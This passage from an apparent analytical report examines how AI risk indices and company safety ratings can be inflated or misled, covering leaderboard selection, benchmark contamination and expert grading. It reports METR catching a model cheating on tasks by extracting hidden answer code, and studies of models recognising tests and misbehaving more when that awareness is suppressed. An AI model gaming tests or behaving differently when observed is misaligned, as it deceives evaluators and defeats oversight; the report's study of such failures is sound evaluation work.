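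NVIDIA was also involved in the other index. According to Fakti.bg, it introduced 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Gray Swan. In a test of hidden malicious instructions, attacks succeeded against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This counts against the suspicion that a partner could hide embarrassing figures, but one bad result doesn't prove that the whole design is neutral.

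Gray Swan has closer ties to the companies it assesses. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the developers that use Gray Swan's security services. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company also sells software that filters dangerous requests and answers, so it may gain customers when its tracker shows that models need protection.

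The tracker's results fit honest measurement at least as well as favouritism. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, which could raise suspicion because of Kolter's board seat, but Google and xAI are customers too, and their models had the two highest rates among those that Fakti.bg lists. Because the test items are private, outsiders still can't rule out subtler effects, such as a choice of scenarios that happens to suit one developer's training.

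These ties also have a benefit, because a company that works with most of the leading developers knows how their models fail and has attacks that an academic group would struggle to collect. Gray Swan, for example, draws on 8.5 million conversations from its public competitions. Excluding everyone with commercial ties would leave index building to people with less money and probably weaker tests. Even the Systemic Risk Index, which university researchers built, needed judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

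Disclosing conflicts of interest and having several organisations run tests are more realistic remedies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, has written both into the rules for RiskRubric, an index that grades AI products from A to F. In June, *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) announced a version in which several organisations run their own tests under one method, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk. They must keep the raw test results for audit and get stable scores when they repeat a test. They may score their own products or those of an affiliate, but must disclose it.

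The same update shows how much a revision can move a score. It drops vendor reputation, which had 5% of the weight, because that dimension mixed a company's record with the behaviour of its model. It adds excessive agency, which measures whether a system stays within its permitted scope. Security falls from 25% to 20%, and the other five dimensions get 16% each. A hypothetical model might score 90 for transparency, 80 for reliability and for safety, 60 for security, 70 for privacy, 100 for reputation and 40 for excessive agency. Its total would fall from 75.5 to 69.6 even if the model had not changed. The new dimension is a better measure of risk than the old one, but a reader comparing the two editions could mistake the lower score for a decline in safety.

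RiskRubric also plans a confidence index that depends on how many organisations contributed to a score. The index is useful only if those organisations run different tests. If three testers use the same public benchmark and a developer has trained its model on it, all three will report the same inflated result, and the confidence index will rise.

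## Evidence that scores can improve while risk does not fall

Some developers inflate scores deliberately, for instance by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Scores can also be inflated without cheating, when test questions get into training data by accident or a model behaves better because it recognises a test. An auditor has to tell these causes apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Much of the evidence comes from tests of what models can do, so it applies to risk indices partly by analogy.

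### Publishing the best of many results

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. They analysed data on about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that some developers could test several versions privately and withhold the scores of those they rejected. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

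*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports entering the same model twice, without telling the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, to see how much scores could differ by chance. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a gap at least this large would appear in about a quarter of such pairs. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly calls the gap expected statistical noise, but a developer who may choose which score to publish can still benefit from that noise.

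The average profit is easy to calculate. Suppose N identical versions have the same true score, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s. On average,

best of N scores = true score + k × s

where k depends only on N. A margin of 20 points means that s is about 10.

| Versions tested | k | Gain in points if s = 10 | Gain in points if s = 5 |
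|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

LMArena estimates the gain from testing many versions at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is consistent with an error of 5 points. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, objects that the simulation mixes chance with real differences between versions, and that the result depends on how large a spread the researchers chose.

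LMArena considers finding the truly best version of a model part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable for a leaderboard of helpful chatbots, but less convincing for a risk index, because a version can be truly better at refusing the test's requests without being better at refusing others.

The operator also argues that the bias fades as visitors keep voting on the released model. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the operator plans to mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive. If the score behaves roughly like an average over all votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point bias only to 6.6 points. Scoring the released model on fresh votes alone would remove the bias at once.

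An index that tests each model once doesn't collect new votes that could correct a lucky score. Suppose the bank's chatbot has a true refusal rate of 90% on hacking requests, and the testers draw 200 new requests for every test. The result has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, and the best of ten tests averages 93.3%. That adds 3.3 of the eight points the chatbot needs for a B, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Drawing new requests doesn't prevent this, because each new set gives the company another chance to get lucky.

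The proposed remedy, as with retesting at a gate, is a register of every attempt. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish all scores permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer may test at once, for example to three. LMArena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Simon Willison objected on his weblog that this does not address the main problem, since a company can still pick which version to release after seeing the scores. The register is untested, but it would make an index easier to audit. Developers would have to reveal unreleased models. An auditor could keep the register confidential to limit that disclosure, but outsiders would then see less.

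### Training on the test's own questions

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect every question that Arena visitors send the model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To find out how useful such data are, they trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples coming from the Arena.

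| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against a Meta model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a set of 500 questions from the Arena, and MMLU is a general test of knowledge. The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, so the training seems to have taught the model little beyond how to answer the Arena's kind of question.

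LMArena objects that ArenaHard has fixed questions and a model as judge, so the result says nothing certain about human votes on the Arena. The objection is fair, but a fixed set of questions with a model as judge is also how the Systemic Risk Index marks many of its items. The experiment may therefore be more relevant to risk indices than to the leaderboard it was about. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena.)

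New questions make training on old questions less useful only if they differ enough from the old ones. Visitors can ask the Arena anything, yet 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases.

### Contamination and broken tests

Outsiders often can't distinguish deliberate training on a test from contamination, in which questions or answers reach the training data by accident. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, models try to repair 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model gets a description of each bug and the unrepaired code, and it passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests. The test is very exposed to contamination because the original repairs are online, where AI developers collect training data.

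*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, the models could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task. This is good evidence that they had been exposed to the material, but it does not show whether the exposure was deliberate.

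OpenAI also had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The reviews found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was tests that required a detail missing from the description, such as a specific function name. Even so, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from the project's release notes that the task had not mentioned.

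About 82 of those 138 problems are faulty, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every sound problem without having memorized any answers would therefore score about 84%. The best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as that improvement. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may be better evidence that a model has memorized answers than that it has become more skilled.

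OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while a separate panel of engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual who audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. This lower figure does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete repairs pass.

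Models had reached the point of passing 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, or 587 tasks. If only 482 tasks are sound, as the engineers' count implies, at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some may be partial repairs that a lenient test accepted, and others may be answers that the model remembered.

An error in a test can make a model look riskier or safer, depending on how the risk index uses the result. OpenAI's safety framework tracks coding ability as a possible source of danger, so contamination of a coding test makes a model look riskier than it is, and an overly strict coding test makes it look safer. In a test of refusals, contamination makes the model look safer.

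### Secret tests against open audits

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret, as Gray Swan does. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately, such as its GDPval, where trained reviewers also grade the answers, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Newer public questions helped somewhat. When OpenAI probed models on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on the older test, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

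Secrecy would have made the faults in SWE-bench Pro harder to find. Its tasks are public, so the individual auditor could examine the benchmark without anyone's permission. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped it before OpenAI's audit, after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

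*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide some or all of their evaluation process, including Chatbot Arena and Scale AI. One risk is unequal access. If the owner of a secret test sells similar questions to one developer as training data, that developer's score will rise, and outsiders will not be able to tell why.

The Systemic Risk Index rewords public questions, which avoids most of this secrecy, but the new wording can change which harm a question tests.

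An index builder could also split one pool of questions at random, publish half and keep the other half secret. Suppose the bank's chatbot refuses 98% of 200 public hacking requests and 90% of 200 secret ones. The eight-point gap has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance and is probably due to training on the public half. A three-point gap could easily be due to chance with this many requests, and detecting it with the same confidence would take about 2,000 requests in each half.

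Outsiders could search the public half for faulty questions. Because the split is random, the secret half should have about the same share of faults. The builder could publish the secret half after retiring its questions. This seems the best compromise for a risk index, although the builder would have to write a new set for every round, and outsiders would have to trust whoever runs the secret half until it is published.

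### Safety scores that follow capability

A test can be uncontaminated and free of faults and still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on many safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Scores on many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability and with the amount of computation used in training. A developer could therefore raise its safety score by training a larger model. The title refers to presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

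If a benchmark's correlation with capability is 0.9, differences in capability account for 81% of the variation in its scores (0.9²). Such a benchmark can still be useful, because a more capable model may give fewer wrong medical answers, which makes it safer for patients. But when the risk is that a model will help with weapons or hacking, capability is part of the danger, so a safety score that rises with capability can be badly misleading.

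The correlations cover benchmarks and models from 2024, so anyone building an index now would have to recalculate them. That requires published scores for many models, which is an argument for openness. The builder could publish each correlation next to the benchmark, or score a model only on how much safer it is than its capability predicts. The second method would reward a poor capability result, a weakness it shares with the Systemic Risk Index's capability slider.

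Capable models don't automatically behave well. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, than by any public model it had tested with the same standard software.

### Three scores from the same runs

METR gave Sol a set of software tasks to measure its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. On some tasks, Sol exploited faults in the test instead of doing the work. In one case, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. This was the model's own behaviour, not an attempt by OpenAI to game the test.

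METR had to decide how to count those runs, and the decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

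If a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three, its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tasks it cheated on are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below the 50% line. For Sol, excluding the cheating removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model.

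Sol's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It used other evidence, including benchmark results supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

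If duties applied above a fixed time horizon, a developer would argue for counting cheating as failure, since that gives the lowest estimate. METR is protected from this pressure because it already used that rule as standard and published the other results too. An index builder can also set its scoring rule in advance and publish the alternatives, with little extra work. The evaluation was less open in another respect, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review was for confidentiality and did not change its conclusions.

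### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. If a model can tell a test from real use, which is called evaluation awareness, its test results may be a poor guide to how it behaves with customers.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published the best-known measurement in September 2025. They read the written reasoning of an experimental version of o3 at different points in its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. On tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which it mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no tests of this kind. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share stayed at zero on tests of capability, so the model had not started mentioning such tests in every setting.

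A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for a risk index only if it changes the model's behaviour. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes two experiments by Apollo and OpenAI that suggest it does, with a clear but partial effect. The model's covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed passages about being tested from its reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages.

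To estimate roughly how far off a score might be, suppose a model always behaves well in the 20.6% of runs where it mentions a test, and misbehaves at its normal rate in the rest. A measured failure rate of 10% would then mean a rate of 12.6% in real use (10 ÷ 0.794), which is a modest error. Hobbhahn's worry is the other 80% of runs, where the model may recognise the test without mentioning it.

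*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a newer study with two authors from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation came from an evaluation. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

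These figures are an upper bound on what models detect unprompted, and they depend on the method. Asking different questions can change a model's result by as much as 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The results also depend on the style of the model that wrote the real-use transcripts, since all the models judged conversations with Claude more natural than those with GPT or Gemini.

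Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites contrary work, including a comparison of 25 models in which changing the context shifted the rate of compliance with requests by more than 1% in only five. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the effects of making a model more aware of tests differ between models in size and direction. An index therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score.

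Secret questions don't solve this problem, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen. More realistic tests may help, but Hobbhahn reports that good ones now take Apollo much longer to build. Testers also have to fit the scenario to the model's mistaken assumptions. In one test, OpenAI's o4-mini rejected the scenario's claim that it had a successor, so Apollo changed the scenario.

Testers can also take a real conversation, remove the last answer and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style remained even after they replaced nine messages. A test built from private conversations is also closed to outsiders, since a developer can't simply show them its customers' chats.

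Evaluators can also alter the model's internal activity. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Hobbhahn describes, suppressing some features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. This gives an estimate of how the model might act if it didn't suspect a test, but only someone with access to the model's internals can produce or check that estimate. Hobbhahn also worries that any remedy might only make the model's awareness of being tested harder to detect.

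Li and colleagues recommend that testers report a benchmark's results together with a measure of how easily models recognise the benchmark. Their method needs only ordinary access to a model, so an outsider can repeat it. An index builder could also use it to give less weight to tests that models recognise most easily.

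## Ratings of AI companies from documents and surveys

People who grade AI companies for an index mostly read documents, so the ratings don't depend on whether a model recognises that it is being tested. However, the companies write most of those documents, so a company can raise its rating by describing itself better, even if its behaviour doesn't improve.

A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year.

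### How seven experts grade nine companies

The July 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six dimensions, which the institute calls domains. Risk Assessment has six indicators, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Current Harms has nine, including benchmark results, safety incidents and military use. Information Sharing has ten, and Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each.

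The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from news stories, research papers, benchmark results and model cards (the reports companies publish with new models). They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that companies rarely make public, such as whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. They sorted everything into grading sheets for seven independent experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

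Each expert gives the companies a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise and decides how much each indicator counts. The Future of Life Institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the total. The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

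| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
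| Mistral | not rated | 0.33 | F | No |

Press accounts of the ranking disagree. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of the institute's order. The institute also gives OpenAI two different grades, a C on the scorecard and a C+ in one passage of the text. The C is probably right, since a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives a C.

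OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03. A single expert can change a score by more than that. If four experts grade a domain and one of them raises a company's grade from C to B, the domain score rises by 0.25 and the total by 0.04.

Outsiders can't recompute the totals, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only a letter for each domain. Each letter covers a range of scores. An F, for example, can be anything from 0 to just under 0.7. xAI's six published letters are consistent with a total anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95, and Z.ai's with one from 0.57 to 1.07, so readers can't tell from the letters which company scored higher.

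Confidentiality may protect the experts from pressure by the companies they grade. The institute could keep that protection and still publish numerical domain scores and the spread of the experts' grades.

One advantage of leaving the weights to the experts is that a company can't look up how many points a new policy would earn, as it can with KYA's public code. This makes it harder to work out which changes would raise its grade with the least effort. The experts can also discount a policy that a company ignores. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, for example, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A checklist that covered only the policy would not have counted this against Meta.

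### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

SaferAI, another nonprofit, took a much stricter approach in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The study scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

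A framework scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". The criteria belong to four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged each one to be.

Anthropic has the highest total, 34%, which is the average of its four dimension scores (26%, 21%, 41% and 49%). OpenAI follows with 33%, the median is 18%, and Cohere is last with 8%. Anyone can reproduce all 12 totals from the dimension scores to within rounding. The study also gives the quotations and reasoning behind each of its 780 scores, so a reader can dispute a specific one, for example by arguing that a passage deserves 50% instead of 25%.

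The researchers acknowledge that, because they score only the text, a company could get a good score for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. They also can't tell whether a company follows its framework. xAI, for instance, promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

Text is also easy to change. The researchers calculated that a company with the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. They reasonably take this as a sign that better frameworks are feasible, but a company could also get most of the way to 54% by copying the strongest passages from its rivals, without hiring any risk staff. A score based only on text therefore fails the practical definition of non-circumventable unless companies face serious consequences for false promises.

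The study discloses a conflict of interest. SaferAI, which chose the criteria, helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The help may simply have made the framework better, but an outside check of G42's scores would be worthwhile.

The two ratings aren't fully independent either, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain. Their agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. They disagree about the next two companies. SaferAI's researchers put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. The institute's experts, who also had other evidence, gave Google DeepMind a much higher total score than Meta.

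### What a missing answer means

A company that publishes nothing about a safety practice may not have the practice, or may have chosen not to talk about it. The institute admits it has trouble telling these cases apart. Its grading sheet on dangerous capabilities marks DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as "Not Mentioned" for both biological and cyber risks.

The institute has no formula for such gaps and leaves them to the experts, who don't always agree. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. Answering the survey is also an indicator, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit for that indicator and may leave gaps in several others.

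The four companies that didn't answer the 2026 survey rank in the last four places. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. But this pattern doesn't show that not answering caused the low scores, since a company with little to report has less reason to answer.

xAI's results allow a rough check, because it answered the previous survey but not this one. Its grade fell from D to F in Governance and from C to D in Information Sharing, two domains where survey answers matter a lot. However, Z.ai did answer the 2026 survey and also fell from D to F in Governance. The experts may simply have become stricter, or the panel's new member may have graded differently, so the missing answers probably explain only part of xAI's decline.

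SaferAI's researchers always give 0% for anything a framework doesn't mention. This rule is easy to audit, but it applies only to companies that have a framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 but hadn't published it by the time of the study. The study lists them in a footnote without a score, while Cohere, which published its framework as promised, received the lowest score.

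The AI Pluralism Index, which rates how much the people affected by AI can influence its development, treats missing evidence as a separate category. It reports one score that counts unknown practices as absent, another that excludes them, and the share of practices with evidence.

Suppose an index scores companies on ten equally weighted practices. Company A has four of them and lacks one, and nothing is known about the other five. Company B discloses everything and has five of the ten.

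| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown counts as absent | 40% | 50% |
| Unknown left out | 80% | 50% |
| Share of practices with evidence | 50% | 100% |

The choice of rule reverses the order and changes what a company gains by hiding information. If the index leaves unknowns out, B can raise its score from 50% to 100% by concealing its five failures. If unknowns count as absent, hiding them gains it nothing, and disclosing a practice it does have can only help. The second rule is much harder to game, although it will be unfair to a careful company that publishes little. Reporting the share of known practices next to the score at least lets readers see how much of a low score comes from missing information.

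Raters have almost nothing to score for some products. The AI Agent Index, which documents what developers disclose about their agents, found no published internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents. Giving all 25 a zero would rate agents whose developers privately ran good tests the same as agents that nobody tested.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in its first appearance in the institute's index. The company said the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV. Mistral's models are open-weight, so users can modify them. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times about the survey without getting an answer.

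The objection has some merit, because one indicator scores companies on how well they stop customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, and a company has little control over this once people have downloaded the model. But removable safeguards are a real risk, so a lower score on that indicator may be correct. Most of the other indicators apply to any developer. A company that releases open models can still publish a whistleblowing policy or test for dangerous capabilities.

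The objection can also explain only part of Mistral's low score. The indicator about safeguards belongs to Current Harms, where Mistral got an F. If the experts had given it a B−, the best grade any company got in that domain, its total would have risen by at most 0.5, to 0.83. Mistral would have passed xAI and DeepSeek but not Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, which also release open models and both got a C− in Current Harms.

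### Whether scores follow conduct or disclosure

In five of the institute's six domains, most of the evidence is what companies publish about themselves. The exception is Current Harms, which the institute describes as covering demonstrated outcomes instead of commitments. It counts for a sixth of the total.

Meta, for example, rose from sixth place to fourth. It had published a fuller safety framework, and its Safety Frameworks grade rose from D+ to C−. It also improved in Risk Assessment, Governance and Information Sharing. But its Current Harms grade fell from D+ to D−, and one expert cited a jury's $375 million finding against Meta over children's safety. On Current Harms alone, Meta would rank behind Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai.

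Some of the improvement was probably real. Risk Assessment is supposed to count only assessments a company has carried out, and Meta had run more internal and external tests. The fall in Current Harms is also hard to interpret, because the institute had added two indicators to that domain, one on major incidents and one on military use. Meta may have scored badly on these without behaving any worse than before.

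The change in rank exaggerates the improvement as well. Meta would have been fourth in July even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that score. A company's score is a better guide than its rank to whether it has become safer, and its grades for each domain are better still.

The pledges to pause are a better test because the direction of the change is clear. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each said they would stop development or deployment under certain conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have since weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on its competitors. One expert wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

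| Company | Safety Frameworks, December 2025 | Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |

Only Google DeepMind's grade fell. The experts liked other parts of Anthropic's new framework, such as its definitions, risk tiers and outside reviews. These strengths seem to have compensated for the weaker pledge within the same domain. Because the experts set their own weights and keep their grades private, outsiders can't tell how much the weaker pledge counted against Anthropic.

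The four companies dropped the promise that would have been hardest to keep, to stop regardless of what rivals do, and two of them got a better grade. The higher grades can be defended, because such a promise is worth little if the company would break it under pressure, and the public may learn more from a detailed framework that states its condition honestly. But an index could prevent such increases by requiring the most important commitments for a high grade.

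Scores in the index reflect a company's conduct when outsiders have exposed it. xAI got an F in Current Harms after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others, including minors. Alibaba Cloud's record on whistleblowing includes retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault. Scores for conduct therefore depend partly on how closely journalists and courts look at a company, which may favour companies that get less press coverage.

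### The case for rewarding disclosure

Index designers can avoid presenting disclosure as safety by measuring only disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford, uses 100 indicators to score developers only on what they reveal about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers began asking developers to submit information instead of only searching for it themselves. The rise is unlikely to reflect a comparable gain in safety over those seven months. In the 2025 edition, which used revised indicators, the average fell to about 40.

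Such an index still has safety value, because independent testers can contradict a developer's result only if the developer has published it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what they report.

xAI's framework is a good example. The draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber abilities. The final version, from August, no longer had those thresholds. SaferAI's researchers could point this out only because xAI had published the draft. In the same way, the institute's experts could criticise four companies for weakening their pledges because the older versions were public. DeepSeek has no framework, so it had no pledge to weaken.

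Published promises can also have legal force under SB 53, a Californian law that allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. Such a fine is small for a leading developer, but it makes copying a rival's promises a little less attractive. It also gives companies a reason to write vaguely, since it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to act "as appropriate". SaferAI's ratings give them a reason to be specific, because vague wording lowers their scores.

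A company can draw criticism by disclosing more than others. OpenAI was the only one of the nine to say when outside testing took place relative to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks earlier. Other companies may do the same or worse, but nobody can criticise them without evidence. If companies get lower grades for disclosing more, the next survey will get fewer honest answers.

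One remedy is to grade disclosure and conduct separately. OpenAI would then get full credit for answering the question and a low mark for the conduct it disclosed, while a company that didn't answer would get no credit for either. Companies could also publish a change log with each new version of a framework. SaferAI's researchers note that without one, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment.

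Even so, the institute says it can't verify what individual companies report and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation.

### xAI and Z.ai on two indices

A company's rating for conduct can differ widely from the rating of its models. The Future of Life Institute, which rates conduct, gives xAI an F and Z.ai a D−, but both reportedly get a C+ on the Systemic Risk Index, which tests how models respond to harmful requests. xAI's published total of 59.6 out of 100 fits that grade if the index's 15 grades are equally wide, because a C+ would then cover scores from 53.3 to 60.

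The same letter means different things on the two scales. C+ is the highest grade given on the institute's index, and only Anthropic received it. On the Systemic Risk Index, xAI has a C+ with a score about 14 points below Anthropic's 73.5. Comparing the letters directly therefore overstates the disagreement, though it is still large.

Most of that difference probably comes from what each index measures. A model can refuse requests for help with weapons even if its developer has no whistleblowing policy and didn't answer a survey. Existential Safety and Governance, where both companies have an F, make up a third of the institute's total. The Systemic Risk Index leaves out company governance and has no dimension for sexualised images, which contributed to xAI's F in Current Harms. The dates differ too. The institute's evidence ends in June and covers Grok 4.1 and Z.ai's GLM-5, while the Systemic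 Risk Index came out in September.

The institute's ranking of Z.ai above xAI also shows that its scores depend on more than disclosure. xAI has published a safety framework and Z.ai has not, and xAI has better grades in Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment. Both have a D in Information Sharing. Z.ai is ahead overall because it has a C− in Current Harms and xAI has an F. That gap is worth between 0.17 and 0.33 points in the total score, and Z.ai leads by 0.23.

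That lead may not last. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, at 0.62 and xAI at 1.23. Z.ai's score rose to 1.12 by December and fell to 0.88 the following July. A company's safety practices can change within six months, but changes this large in its score could also come from new evidence, new indicators or different graders.

A test of the model gives the bank some idea of how its chatbot will respond to a customer who wants help with a crime. The company rating is more useful for judging whether the supplier would look for a fault after the sale and tell the bank about it. If the bank averaged the two ratings, xAI would get a grade in the D range, which describes neither the model nor the company.

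## What happened when other industries were governed by indices

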